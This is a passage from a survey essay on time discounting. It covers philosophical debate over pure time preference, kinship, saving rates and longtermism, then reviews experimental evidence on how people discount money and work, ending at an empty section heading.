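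Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, calls this roughly the best justification of discounting but argues that it fails because different connections fade at different speeds. Suppose that memories and character traits matter equally, and that half of the remaining memories and a fifth of the remaining traits disappear each day. A unit of wellbeing in two days is then worth 0.68 as much as a unit tomorrow, while a unit in three days is worth 0.72 as much as a unit in two days. The discount rate falls because after a while mostly the durable connections are left, just as it falls in a group with a patient and an impatient member.

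Someone with a falling discount rate can trade away her own wellbeing. In Ahmed's example, which uses exaggerated numbers, Alice expects 60 units of wellbeing on both Wednesday and Thursday.

1. On Monday she counts a Thursday unit as 0.8 of a Wednesday unit. She accepts an offer of 30 more units on Thursday for 20 fewer on Wednesday, which leaves her with 40 and 90.
2. On Tuesday she counts a Thursday unit as only 0.2 of a Wednesday unit. She now gives up 40 units on Thursday for 10 more on Wednesday.
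3. She ends up with 50 units on each day, so both days are worse than if she had refused both offers.

Alice falls into this trap because she discounts the same way every day. She would escape it if she became more patient at the right speed, but Ahmed sees no reason why having lived longer should make her care more about next week. He argues only against Parfit's defence. A person with a constant positive discount rate would avoid the trap, but fading connections give her no reason to have a constant rate.

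Podgorski doubts that psychological connections matter in the way Parfit supposed. In one example, Jekyll needs a painful operation and a pill that will remove his memories and change his personality for a day. The operation will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. If weak connections made pain matter much less, he should choose the two-hour operation. Podgorski thinks Jekyll should clearly choose the one-hour operation, and it is hard to disagree. Many people do care less about the projects of a future self with different values, but pain will be unpleasant whatever that self values.

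Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, denies that rationality requires even a constant rate. Alice loses only if she meets someone who knows when she will change her mind and what she will then pay, and she may have good reason to think she will never meet such a person. People's tastes also change for ordinary reasons. Callender imagines someone who buys a bright orange car because he wanted one ten years ago, which seems more strange than rational. He also questions whether anyone can separate "pure" time preference from everything that comes with time, such as aging, dying and knowing that both will happen. A being that didn't change in these ways might have no reason to discount, but Callender thinks we can learn little from that about what people should do.

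Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, accepts a conditional version of this argument, that if discounting is permissible at all, so is discounting at a changing rate. But he denies that discounting is permissible, and takes a rate of zero as the standard. Callender's point about ageing is correct for most real choices, but a person can account for ageing and the risk of death directly. The dentist's patient has already done so and still has to decide whether the two hours are worse.

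### The case against discounting other people

Ramsey and the economist Arthur Pigou explained pure time preference as an error. Ramsey attributed it to "weakness of the imagination", and Pigou thought that people's "telescopic faculty" is defective, so that future pleasures look smaller than they are. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, quote Pigou's conclusion that the state should to some degree protect the future against this irrationality and against people's preference for themselves over their descendants. That preference is selfishness, which a better imagination might not correct.

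In Parfit's best-known example, someone leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child. The child did not exist when the person left the glass, but the wound hurts as much as it would have hurt a child the next day. If δ is 2% a year, the later wound counts for about 14% as much as the earlier one. A wound after five hundred years would count for about 1/20,000 as much.

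In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Tyler Cowen and Parfit applied the same reasoning to deaths. At a rate of 5%, one death next year outweighs about 37 billion deaths in 500 years (1.05⁴⁹⁹, since they are 499 years apart), which is more than four times the number of people now alive. An official who used this rate would accept the extinction of a future population as large as today's to prevent one death next year. Even at 1%, the earlier death outweighs about 143 later ones.

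The philosopher Simon Caney, who rejects utilitarianism, argues that when someone lives doesn't make her more deserving or her needs more pressing, so it shouldn't affect what others owe her. John Rawls, a prominent critic of utilitarianism, also rejected pure time preference. Opposition to discounting therefore has support beyond the British utilitarian tradition, which the economist William Nordhaus once suggested was its source.

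Greaves sets out two further arguments. One, which she credits to Cowen, uses the Pareto condition. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, perhaps because doctors can store the embryo from which she will grow. Her life would contain 80 units of wellbeing now or 90 a hundred years later, and nobody else is affected. The later life is better for Sarah and worse for no one, so the Pareto condition ranks it higher. At δ = 1%, however, 90 units a century later count as only 33, so the discounter ranks the earlier life higher. Such choices are rare, but the example shows that discounting can rank the worse outcome for the only person affected above the better one.

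The other argument applies the same weights to the past. At a 5% discount rate, a death 500 years ago was 39 billion times as bad as a death today, which nobody believes. A discounter can avoid this by discounting only from the present onwards. But then each generation discounts from a different date, so later generations will regret that earlier ones refused to make some sacrifices, just as Ben regretted his choice of doughnuts.

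### Growth, risk and opportunity cost

Much of the intuitive appeal of discounting comes from facts that usually go with a later date. Cowen and Parfit account for each of these facts directly, then ask whether the date itself gives any further reason to discount.

The ηg term in the Ramsey rule already accounts for growth by giving less weight to benefits for richer people, but growth is no reason to give less weight to benefits for someone who is poor in 2126. Parfit objected that a discount for average growth treats unlucky people in the future as less important merely because their contemporaries are well off. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that those contemporaries should be the ones to help. A wealthy Victorian would have had to sacrifice a lot to reduce today's poverty, whereas a modern billionaire could do it easily. This is a fair point about who should help, but it doesn't protect poor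 people whose rich contemporaries refuse to help or can't repair the harm.

Distant effects are also harder to predict. A planner can multiply each effect by its probability, and the expected effect need not fall steadily with time. If a waste container has a 1% chance of leaking in its first century and a 50% chance in its fifth, the expected harm is fifty times greater in the later century. Discounting at 1% a year over those four centuries divides the later harm by about 54, so the planner would count the harm in the two centuries as nearly equal. Parfit thought we should say that a prediction is less likely to be true, not that the harm would matter less if it happened.

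The opportunity cost argument is the most persuasive of the three. At a return of 4%, £1,000 grows to about £50,000 in a century, so a company that expects to cause £50,000 of damage in a hundred years could put £1,000 in a fund now and compensate the victims in full. It could then reasonably count the damage as a cost of £1,000 today. But the reasoning fails if nobody sets up the fund, or if the victims die and no payment can compensate them. It also doesn't apply to benefits that people can't invest. In one of Parfit's examples, a new airport would destroy a beautiful stretch of countryside. People can't invest this year's enjoyment of the view to get more enjoyment later, so the return on capital is no reason to count later visitors' enjoyment for less.

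A single yearly discount rate can still be a convenient approximation when growth, risk and returns change smoothly. Cowen and Parfit object that an analyst who uses one can no longer tell which of these considerations it reflects, and will use it in cases where none of them applies.

### Partiality towards people near in time

The economist Kenneth Arrow defended pure time preference by appealing to ordinary morality, which lets people favour their friends and families over strangers. Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn made a similar argument in response to the economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change. Stern called it the only ethical argument with "some traction" for a positive δ, the rate of pure time preference. In *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, Mogensen (2022) develops it into a view he calls discounting for kinship. On this view, later generations count for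 less because our ties weaken with each generation, from our children to our grandchildren and beyond.

This defence answers Caney's principle. Mogensen cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think other people have a lower moral status or that everyone should put her first. His reason is agent-relative, meaning that it depends on his relationship to her. A generation could likewise have reasons to favour its children without thinking later people matter less in themselves.

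Parfit accepted that kinship could justify some discounting, but he raised two objections to using it to set a standard rate. One was that special relationships make no difference when someone inflicts grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Many people would divert a runaway trolley from five strangers towards one, but they would have a much stronger reason not to if the one were their own child. Even so, partiality has limits. A parent may refuse to sacrifice her child for five strangers, but this doesn't make it acceptable to leave broken glass where only strangers' children play.

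Parfit's other objection concerns the shape of the discount. Partiality adds extra weight on top of what we owe to everybody, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a living stranger. Suppose a child counts ten times as much as a stranger, a generation lasts 30 years and the extra weight halves with each generation:

| Generation | Weight (stranger = 1) | Yearly rate since the previous generation |
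|---|---|---|
| Children | 10 | – |
| Grandchildren | 5.5 | 2.0% |
| Great-grandchildren | 3.25 | 1.8% |
| Fourth | 2.13 | 1.4% |
| Fifth | 1.56 | 1.0% |
| Tenth | 1.02 | 0.06% |

Kinship therefore supports a rate that declines towards zero, not a steady one. In a 2019 talk, Mogensen used Parfit's constraint to test a rate of 1.5% over 500 years. Anyone who gave people that far in the future so little weight would have to value one living relative above 1,710 living strangers, which he considers excessive clan loyalty. He accepts that a declining rate makes a society's plans inconsistent over time, but thinks this is tolerable because a society consists of different people at different dates, and each generation has its own children to favour.

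Kinship gives no reason to discount the wellbeing of strangers according to when they live. Most people in rich countries are equally unrelated to the present and future inhabitants of poor ones. Partiality puts their relatives ahead of everyone else, but it gives them no reason to favour providing clean water in a poor country today over protecting that country from climate change in a century. Kinship also gives each person different discount rates for different people, whereas a government needs one rate for everyone.

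Mogensen responds that climate policy is a decision for the whole world community, which can have reasons that no member has alone. He imagines two mothers, Hiroko and Nadezhda, whose sons are drowning alongside a stranger, and who can together save two of the three. Hiroko alone has no reason to prefer Nadezhda's son to the stranger, but together the mothers have most reason to save both boys. In the same way, the next generation are the world community's children and later generations are its more distant relatives, so none of them are strangers to it.

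This is the strongest version of the argument, but it doesn't clearly imply that partiality declines with each generation. In a population of constant size, each person has on average two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren, who each get a half, a quarter and an eighth of their ancestry from that person, so the shares in every generation add up to one. If partiality follows shared ancestry, then humanity as a whole is as closely related to the tenth generation as to the first. Mogensen doesn't reduce kinship to biology, so he could reply that partiality depends on raising and knowing one's children. People know their children and often their grandchildren, but hardly anyone knows a great-great-grandchild. That would suggest that partiality falls steeply over two or three generations and then stays flat.

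A community could also favour everyone now alive over everyone not yet born, because its members live and work together. It might give the present generation a weight of 1 and every later generation a weight of 0.5. This has the same form as present bias with a discount factor of 1 between later generations. Each generation would want the next to save for the one after, but would itself have a reason to leave the saving to the next.

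Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, makes the stronger claim that nearness in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives, whatever other ties people have. In a thought experiment, someone trapped in a bunker can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill the 5,000 people of a town in five days, and the other will kill the 6,000 people of another town in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd asked thought she should save the 5,000, which requires a discount of only about 0.26% a year. Pigou's explanation doesn't fit this answer well, since 6,000 strangers in seventy years need be no harder to imagine than 5,000 strangers now, particularly if society hardly changes in between. But respondents may still doubt that the second missile will work, or expect someone else to find a way to stop it, even when the thought experiment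 rules this out.

Parfit's comparison with space challenges all these views. Family and fellow citizens tend to live near us, yet nobody proposes that moral importance should fall by some percentage per yard. At 1% per 100 kilometres, a person 10,000 kilometres away would count for 37% as much as a neighbour. An official who rejects such a rate and considers the actual relationships instead should do the same for time. Lloyd thinks the comparison doesn't defeat his view, and bases his defence on the region of space and time that an agent can affect. In his after-dinner talk, Ramsey applied his "perspective" to both space and time, and described the stars as small as threepenny bits. This describes how people feel, but few would accept it as a guide to decisions such as whether to bomb a distant place.

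Lloyd also argues that discounting is plausible only if the weights on future wellbeing level off above zero. He and Parfit therefore agree that the yearly discount rate must eventually fall to zero, although they disagree about whether time itself matters. The case for partiality does not support the constant rate that most economic models use.

### How much the present would have to save

Arrow also argued that if all generations count equally and capital is productive, the present generation may have to make enormous sacrifices. He calculated that under plausible assumptions it would have to save more than two-thirds of its income.

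1. Suppose that all income comes from capital, K, which yields rK a year, and that the return r stays the same however much society invests.
2. If society saves a share s of its income, capital grows by srK a year. Its growth rate is sr, and with a constant s, consumption grows at the same rate, so g = sr.
3. Society is saving the right amount when r = δ + ηg, by the Ramsey rule. Substituting gives r = δ + ηsr, and therefore s = (r−δ)/(ηr).

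The table shows the share of income that society should save when r = 4%.

| | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1% | 97.5% | 48.75% | 32.5% | 24.4% |
| δ = 1% | 75% | 37.5% | 25% | 18.75% |
| δ = 2% | 50% | 25% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| δ = 3% | 25% | 12.5% | 8.3% | 6.25% |

With δ = 0.1% and η = 1, people would live on 2.5% of their income. Consumption would grow by 3.9% a year and take about 95 years to reach the level that society could enjoy today by saving nothing. With η = 2, people would live on just over half their income, and consumption would take about 34 years to reach that level.

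Rich people also face heavy demands if everyone alive today counts equally, because they could do so much good by giving to the poor. Greaves points out that the demands of giving future wellbeing equal weight are harder to accept, because the beneficiaries will be richer than those who make the sacrifice. The only justification for the sacrifice is that investment turns a small loss into a larger gain.

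Some economists, including Partha Dasgupta, leave δ at zero and conclude that η should be higher. A higher η reduces the saving rate because it gives less weight to gains for people who are already well off. But η also applies to inequality among people alive now, as Stern and his colleague Chris Taylor point out in a reply to Nordhaus quoted by Beard and Kaczmarek. If η = 3, an extra pound does 125 times as much good for someone with a fifth of a rich person's resources as for the rich person. A transfer from the rich person to the poorer one would therefore be worthwhile even if more than 99% of the money were lost on the way. Anyone who raises η to protect the present generation from saving must accept a strong case for redistribution within it. That position is consistent, and many people find it attractive, but it still requires a sacrifice, from the present generation's richest members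 instead of the generation as a whole.

The assumption about capital matters at least as much. As Greaves notes, more technical progress also lowers the best saving rate. Suppose instead that the return on capital, r, falls as capital accumulates, that capital earns a third of all income, and that progress raises incomes by g = 2% a year. In the long run, capital must also grow by 2% a year. Since rK is a third of income, the capital stock K is 1/(3r) times income, and society must save a share g/(3r) of its income. With δ = 0.1%, the Ramsey rule gives r = 2.1% at η = 1 and 4.1% at η = 2. The saving rates, after replacing worn-out capital, are then about 32% and 16%. A society that starts with little capital might have to save more for a time, but the 97.5% figure depends on returns that never fall.

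Cowen and Parfit gave a different answer, which doesn't depend on the model. They argued that future wellbeing can matter equally even if people don't always have to do whatever produces the most wellbeing, because there may be limits to what anyone is morally required to do. A parent may buy her child a bicycle even though the money would do more good elsewhere, without believing that other children's happiness matters less.

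A limit on sacrifice fits Arrow's worry better than a discount rate does. It protects the present generation from large demands but still requires them to meet small ones. Burying broken glass takes a minute, so no limit on sacrifice would excuse someone from doing it, whereas a positive δ makes the wound matter less however easy it is to prevent. A discount rate can also fail to protect the present generation. With δ = 1% and η = 1, people in the first model must still save 75% of their income.

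But a limit is hard to use. Cowen and Parfit's argument gives no figure for how much sacrifice is too much, so somebody has to choose one. A limit also applies to the total sacrifice across all projects, whereas a treasury comparing hundreds of them can apply a rate to each separately. This practical advantage explains some of the appeal of δ, but it doesn't show that future wellbeing is worth less.

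### What a social ranking is for

Philosophers usually read the discounted sum as a measure of how good the world is from an impartial point of view. On that reading, a positive δ means that later wellbeing is worth less, which Caney and Parfit deny. The philosopher J. Paul Kelleher argued in 2017 that economists need not accept this reading. According to Mogensen, Kelleher thinks economists kept the mathematics of Ramsey's theory but not necessarily its utilitarian morality. Their formula could instead rank policies by how much reason a society has to choose them, and those reasons could include special ties and limits on sacrifice.

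Some economists treat the formula this way. Dasgupta, for example, has argued that the choice of η in climate policy should reflect our own responsibility for inequality between generations. An impartial observer who only ranked outcomes would not care who had caused the inequality. Another possible reason for including δ is that a democratic government should follow its citizens' actual preferences.

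Kelleher's argument blocks a quick refutation of discounting, because an economist who uses a positive δ isn't necessarily claiming that a child's pain in 2126 is less bad than the same pain today. But the economist still has to justify the rate, and on this reading the justification has to come from partiality, limits on required sacrifice or something similar. Partiality gives a rate that falls towards zero, and limits on sacrifice depend on the size of the burden, so neither supports a constant δ. Greaves reports the critics' view that it would be clearer to keep an impartial measure of value and state any permissions to favour the present separately. A minister could then see how much future people would lose and decide openly whether present people are entitled to impose that loss. Lloyd notes that Kelleher is somewhat drawn to the idea that people may give priority to those nearer in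 time, but does not defend it.

### When the future is very large

The demands of equal treatment grow with the number of future people. Suppose humanity could maintain a population of eight billion for another million years, with each person living 80 years. About 100 million people would be born each year, or 100 trillion in total. Now suppose a project would reduce the chance of extinction this year by one in a million. The table shows how many lives the project is expected to add if each future life is weighted by its date of birth.

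| δ | Weighted number of future lives | Expected gain from the project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 trillion | 100 million |
| 0.1% | 100 billion | 100,000 |
| 1% | 10 billion | 10,000 |
| 5% | 2.1 billion | 2,100 |

At δ = 0, this tiny reduction in risk is better than saving 50 million people from certain death today. Even a rate of 0.1% makes the gain a thousand times smaller. Longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should be a priority now, depends heavily on such reasoning. The partiality defence also makes least difference in the distant future. If the weights levelled off at a tenth of their present value, as Lloyd's view allows, the project would still be worth about 10 million lives.

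This calculation relies on several assumptions besides a δ of zero, and each is more doubtful than the claim that dates don't matter. It therefore doesn't prove that δ can't be zero, though many people think it does. One of the assumptions is that creating a happy person is as valuable as saving one. Someone who thinks morality is about making people happy, not creating happy people, can reject this without discounting anybody. Greaves notes that the standard framework for discounting takes population size as fixed, so a view about δ doesn't settle how to compare populations of different sizes.

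The calculation also gives full weight to tiny probabilities. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough future would justify almost any sacrifice, and an agent who always reasoned this way could devote all its resources to projects that almost certainly achieve nothing. Discounting doesn't solve this, because the same problem arises with a tiny chance of an enormous benefit tomorrow. Nobody can estimate a one-in-a-million change in extinction risk with much confidence, and a well-meant project could increase the risk instead.

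The remaining objection is that a vast future would leave the present generation with no claims of its own. If enough future people each gained a little from a sacrifice that ruined one person now, the total would always favour the sacrifice. This is an objection to adding up small gains without limit, and it applies equally when the people who gain are alive today. A planner who shares it can refuse to ruin anyone for small benefits to others, whenever they live. A positive δ would block the sacrifice only if the beneficiaries lived late enough, and it would then also block a sacrifice that saved each of their lives.

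Greaves repeats Dasgupta's observation that even if an infinite future requires giving later wellbeing less weight, an arbitrarily small discount rate would be enough. A rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent would make no difference to any decision in the next million years.

The case for reducing the risk of extinction doesn't depend on settling these questions. Extinction would also kill the eight billion people alive today, so even someone who ignored future generations would expect the project to save 8,000 lives. Beard and Kaczmarek, who defend a preference for present over future wellbeing, conclude that this preference probably doesn't weaken the case for such projects. The choice of δ matters more for projects that do nothing for people alive now, such as a store for nuclear waste that will be safe for the next thousand years but might leak after that.

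## Experiments on how people discount their own future

Philosophers who reject pure time preference don't deny that people have it. Since the 1980s, economists and psychologists have run hundreds of experiments to measure how strongly people discount outcomes in their own lives and to test whether they do so by a constant factor. Most of these experiments use money, although the theory is about wellbeing, and much of the later work tries to deal with that mismatch.

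### From one choice to a discount rate

In the standard design, a participant chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Suppose a participant is offered $50 today or a larger sum in three months, and the experimenter raises the larger sum by $2 at a time. She takes the $50 when the alternative is $54 but waits when it is $56, so $55 in three months is worth about as much to her as $50 today. Her discount factor for three months is therefore 50/55 ≈ 0.909. Compounded over a year, this becomes 0.909⁴ ≈ 0.683, a yearly discount rate of 46%. This estimate is rough, because her switching point could be anywhere between $54 and $56, which correspond to yearly rates of 36% and 57%.

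Richard Thaler (1981), in *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency*, asked people directly how large a later prize would have to be to make waiting as attractive as taking a prize now. Collins, in *Exponential discounting anomalies*, gives the median answers for a prize of $15:

| Delay | Sum as good as $15 now | Thaler's yearly rate | Yearly rate r, with γ = 1/(1+r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $30 | 277% | 1,500% |
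| 1 year | $60 | 139% | 300% |
| 3 years | $100 | 63% | 88% |

Thaler's percentages are lower because he assumed continuous compounding, but both columns come from the same answers. An exponential discounter would have the same rate in every row. These people had much higher rates for short delays than for long ones, which is the hyperbolic pattern.

### Size, sign and delay

Frederick and colleagues reviewed three decades of research on discount rates in 2002. They found estimates ranging from below zero to thousands of per cent a year, with no convergence over time. Studies with longer delays tended to find lower rates. But among studies with delays of more than a year, the length of the delay made no difference to the rate, so almost all of the decline happened within the first year.

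The rates also fell as the amounts grew. Thaler's respondents treated $15 now as equal to $60 in a year, $250 as equal to $350, and $3,000 as equal to $4,000, which imply yearly rates of 300%, 40% and 33%. People also discount gains more steeply than losses. In a study by George Loewenstein, receiving $10 now was as good as receiving $21 in a year, but losing $10 now was as bad as losing $15 in a year. He also found that people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay an average of $54 to get it immediately, while those who expected it immediately wanted $126 to wait a year. A single discount factor can't produce all of these answers. Frederick and colleagues point out that people who choose this way usually don't think they have made a mistake.

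In *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (2022), Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues tested whether these patterns occur around the world, using answers from 13,629 people in 61 countries. Each participant first chose between about a tenth of the average monthly household income now and 110% of that sum in a year ($500 or $550 in the United States). The later sum then rose to as much as 150% for those who took the money now, and fell to as little as 101% for those who chose to wait. Other questions involved paying money instead of receiving it, sums ten times as large, and delays of up to two years.

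People discounted the future in every country, and 54% of participants showed at least one of the anomalies. The most common anomaly, found in 40% of participants, was discounting gains more than losses, while 14% became more patient when the sums were larger. On a scale from 0 (always patient) to 19 (always impatient), national averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, but differences between countries explained no more than a fifth of the variation in scores. People in more unequal countries and in countries with high inflation scored higher on average, but a person's income relative to the national median didn't predict their score.

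The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers recruited most participants online, so the samples contained too many young and educated people. The national averages also depend on things other than patience, such as inflation. Prices in Argentina rose by about 50% in 2021. At that rate, a payment that is 10% larger but comes a year later buys only 73% as much, so even a perfectly patient person should take the money now.

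### Other reasons to take the money now

Even with stable prices, someone may choose the earlier sum for reasons other than impatience. One is that each extra dollar adds less to wellbeing than the last. The 46% rate in the first example assumed that $55 is 1.1 times as good as $50. If wellbeing is the square root of money (η = 0.5), $55 is only about 1.05 times as good as $50, and the same answer gives a rate of 21%.

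In 2008, Steffen Andersen and colleagues corrected for this by also asking people in Denmark to choose between lotteries and estimating η from their caution about risk. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) report in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets* that the correction reduced the estimated discount rate from 25% to 10%. But caution about lotteries may be a poor guide to how people value money they are certain to receive.

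Distrust of the experimenter can look like present bias. Suppose someone doesn't discount at all but thinks that any later payment has a 5% chance of never arriving. She values a later payment of $100 at $95, however long the delay. This implies a yearly discount rate of about 1,340% if the delay is one week, and 5.3% if it is one year. She makes the same choices as someone with a present-bias factor of β = 0.95 and no other discounting. Collecting a later payment may also take more effort than accepting cash in the laboratory, which can look like present bias too.

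Experimenters can reduce both problems with a front-end delay, which puts even the earlier payment in the future. To test for present bias, they compare these choices with ones where the earlier payment is immediate.

Access to credit can also make patience harder to measure. If a participant can borrow at 15%, she should wait for any payment that grows faster than that and borrow if she needs cash sooner. Her answers would then reveal the interest rate on her loan rather than her patience, as Ramsey's point about borrowing and lending implies. Someone who can't borrow and has rent to pay may take the earlier sum no matter how patient she is. These effects seem modest in practice. Andreoni and Sprenger cite one experiment in which explaining market interest rates made participants only slightly more patient, and another in which participants' credit records were generally unrelated to their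 choices.

### Dividing money between two dates

Andreoni and Sprenger designed an experiment to measure discounting and diminishing benefits together. They let participants divide a budget between two dates instead of choosing one payment or the other. Someone who gets the same benefit from every dollar puts the whole budget on whichever date is worth more to her, while someone with diminishing benefits spreads the money out. By varying the interest rate and the dates, the researchers can estimate the discount rate, η and β from the same set of choices.

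In January 2009, 97 students at the University of California, San Diego, each made 45 decisions about how to divide 100 tokens between an earlier date (the same day, or one or five weeks later) and a date five, ten or fourteen weeks after that. In one decision, a token was worth 16 cents on the earlier date and 20 cents on the later one, so a student could have $16 early, $20 late or a mixture.

The researchers took unusual care to make payments on different dates equally convenient and trustworthy. They delivered every payment by cheque to the student's campus mailbox, even those due on the day of the experiment. They added $5 to the payment on each date, so every student received two cheques regardless of their choices, and gave students a professor's business card in case a cheque didn't arrive. In a survey, 97% of the students said they trusted they would be paid.

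Andreoni and Sprenger estimated a yearly discount rate of 30% and an η of about 0.08, meaning the benefit of each extra dollar hardly diminished. They found no present bias, with an estimated β of 1.004. These estimates average over differences between students, 37% of whom never split their tokens between the two dates.

The cheques reached the mailboxes some hours after the decisions, which may have been too late to tempt anyone. *How soon is now?* (2020) tested this with 494 people in Kenya, using a mobile phone service that transfers money instantly. It found evidence of present bias when same-day payments arrived straight after the session, with estimates of β between 0.90 and 0.92, but no strong evidence of it when they arrived at the close of the business day.

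### Money and unpleasant work

People don't necessarily enjoy money when they receive it. A student who receives $20 today may spend it next month, and one who will receive $20 next month may spend savings today. Work is different because people can't save it or trade it with a bank.

Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, compared choices about money and work in an experiment at the University of California, Berkeley. Their main analysis covers 80 participants, who transcribed blurry Greek letters and played a simplified Tetris. Participants divided these tasks between two dates a week apart, once in advance and again on the first date, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision. On the first date, participants assigned about 9% less work to that day than they had in advance. The estimated β was 0.89 for work and 0.97 for money.

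Augenblick and colleagues observed the same people revising their own plans, which is stronger evidence of present bias than a hyperbolic curve measured on one day. When offered a free way to make their earlier plan more binding, 59% accepted, but few would pay even 25 cents for it. Those who accepted the free offer were more present-biased on average.

Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used Andreoni and Sprenger's method. About 77% of the estimates were below 1. The averages depend somewhat on the statistical model, but in both models present bias is stronger for work:

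| | Money | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Average β, weighting precise estimates more | 0.994 | 0.907 |
| Average β, allowing for differences between studies | 0.976 | 0.880 |
| Estimates used | 193 | 24 |

Less precise estimates tended to show more present bias, which suggests that some imprecise results without it were never published. Two ways of correcting for this leave the average estimate for work between 0.90 and 0.93, but a third raises it to 0.99. Nine studies of work are too few to show which correction is best.

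Later experiments also support the finding that people show more present bias over work than over money. Cerrone et al. (2026) recruited 138 people online for a three-day study, which 115 completed. Participants chose how many typing tasks to do on each day at different rates of pay, and received all their pay on the third day. The researchers varied the dates of the decision and the work to measure present bias over money and work separately. Participants assigned 14% more tasks to future days than to the day of the decision. The estimates of β were 0.70–0.79 for work and 0.95–1.09 for money.

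Cerrone et al. also asked participants to predict their later choices. The predictions corresponded to a β of 0.80–0.88 for work, so participants expected some present bias, but less than they had. They fall between the naive and the sophisticated homeowner in the roof repair example.

Experimenters usually carry out only one of each participant's decisions, chosen at random, which may hide some present bias. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far greater present bias when a choice was certain to take effect than when it might not.

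### Hyperbolic choices without any delay

In experiments with money, measured discount rates are much higher over short delays than over long ones, yet people show little present bias when researchers test for it directly. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) argue that most of this hyperbolic pattern arises because people find it hard to work out what a delayed payment is worth.

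In one experiment, 500 people recruited online valued delayed payments and also did a matching task with no delay. For example, where the first task asked them to value $50 in 12 months, the matching task asked them to value "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each step reduced the payment by 4% and the researchers paid the result immediately. The correct value is 50 × 0.96¹² ≈ $30.60. Impatience can't affect the answer, and anyone who gives a different value risks losing money.

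Participants undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. To see how this resembles hyperbolic discounting, suppose someone applies a constant factor of 0.96 per month but doesn't trust her calculation, so she moves each answer a fifth of the way towards half the payment:

| Delay | Correct value of $100 | Her answer | Yearly rate her answer implies |
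|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $96.00 | $86.80 | 447% |
| 1 year | $61.30 | $59.00 | 69% |
| 7 years | $3.20 | $12.60 | 34% |

Her true rate is 63% at every delay. An experimenter who took her answers at face value would conclude that she discounts hyperbolically.

In the experiment, the yearly discount fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year of delay. In the matching task, it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 additional steps, which is 86% as much. People who gave low values in one task also tended to give low values in the other, with a correlation of 0.34. This is about as high as the correlation between a person's answers to the same questions about delay when asked several months apart.

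Enke and colleagues have other evidence for a shared cause, which a shared pattern alone doesn't prove. They asked another 645 people how sure they were of each answer and repeated some questions. Among answers that people were certain of and gave consistently, the decline in the discount rate was only about a tenth as strong as among the rest. The pattern also appeared when the researchers compared more and less certain answers from the same person, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because people who are sure of their answers are better at arithmetic. It appeared again when 500 people chose between food delivery vouchers that they could receive. Making the questions harder, for example by writing $40 as "(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12", made choices more hyperbolic.

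Under any discount function, whether exponential or hyperbolic, the discount over a year must equal the discount over the first six months combined with the discount over the next six. Enke and colleagues' participants discounted more in total when they considered the two halves separately, which also counts against all such functions. They did so to the same extent in the task without delay.

These findings undermine the common inference from falling discount rates to hyperbolic discounting. When Enke and colleagues fitted the standard model to the task without delay, they got β = 0.85, which many researchers would have reported as strong present bias. The shape of a discount curve measured on a single day is therefore poor evidence of whether people's underlying preferences are exponential or hyperbolic.

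Present bias remains, but in a weaker form. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments four to six months later, the implied yearly discount fell by three to four percentage points. Valuation errors don't explain this, because the time between the payments stayed the same and the corresponding change in the task without delay had the opposite effect. Errors in handling long delays also don't easily explain why people at Berkeley repeatedly did less work than they had planned a week before.

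### Soldiers, savers and large sums

Laboratory stakes are small, and people might behave differently when much more money is involved. In *The Personal Discount Rate*, John Warner and Saul Pleeter (2001) studied more than 65,000 people who left the US military as it downsized in the early 1990s. Each could choose between a lump sum and yearly payments.

Someone with ten years of service could take one and a half times their annual basic pay at once, or a quarter of it each year for twenty years, starting immediately. The two options are worth the same when the yearly discount factor γ satisfies 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁹ = 6, which gives γ ≈ 0.84 and a discount rate of about 19%. At 7%, roughly what the US government then paid to borrow, the yearly payments were worth almost twice as much as the lump sum. Yet about half the officers and more than 90% of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum,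 which saved the government about $1.7 billion. Warner and Pleeter estimated individual discount rates from zero to over 30%.

High rates therefore aren't limited to small or hypothetical sums. Each person made only one choice, though, which shows whether their rate was above or below the break-even point but not how it changes with delay. Many were also about to lose their salary and may have needed money to move house, pay off debts or start a business. For someone who could borrow only at 25%, taking the lump sum was sensible even with no pure time preference.

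In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested whether people would restrict their own future choices. Working with a bank in the Philippines, they surveyed 1,777 current and former customers and offered a randomly chosen 710 of them a savings account that locked their money away until a date they chose or until they reached a savings target they set. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one. An exponential discounter has no reason to give up access to money for nothing in return, but 202 of the 710 customers (28%) opened the account. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group that received the offer than in the control group.

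Women whose survey answers showed more patience about future trade-offs than about immediate ones were more likely to open the account, as theories of present bias predict. The researchers found no such link for men. Some customers may have wanted to protect their savings from relatives who asked for money, rather than from their own future decisions. The 72% who declined may have been time consistent, unaware of their bias or worried about emergencies. Cerrone et al. cite evidence that making people more aware of their inconsistency can reduce their demand for commitment. The number of people who accept such an offer is therefore a poor measure of how many are present-biased.

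### Other people's futures

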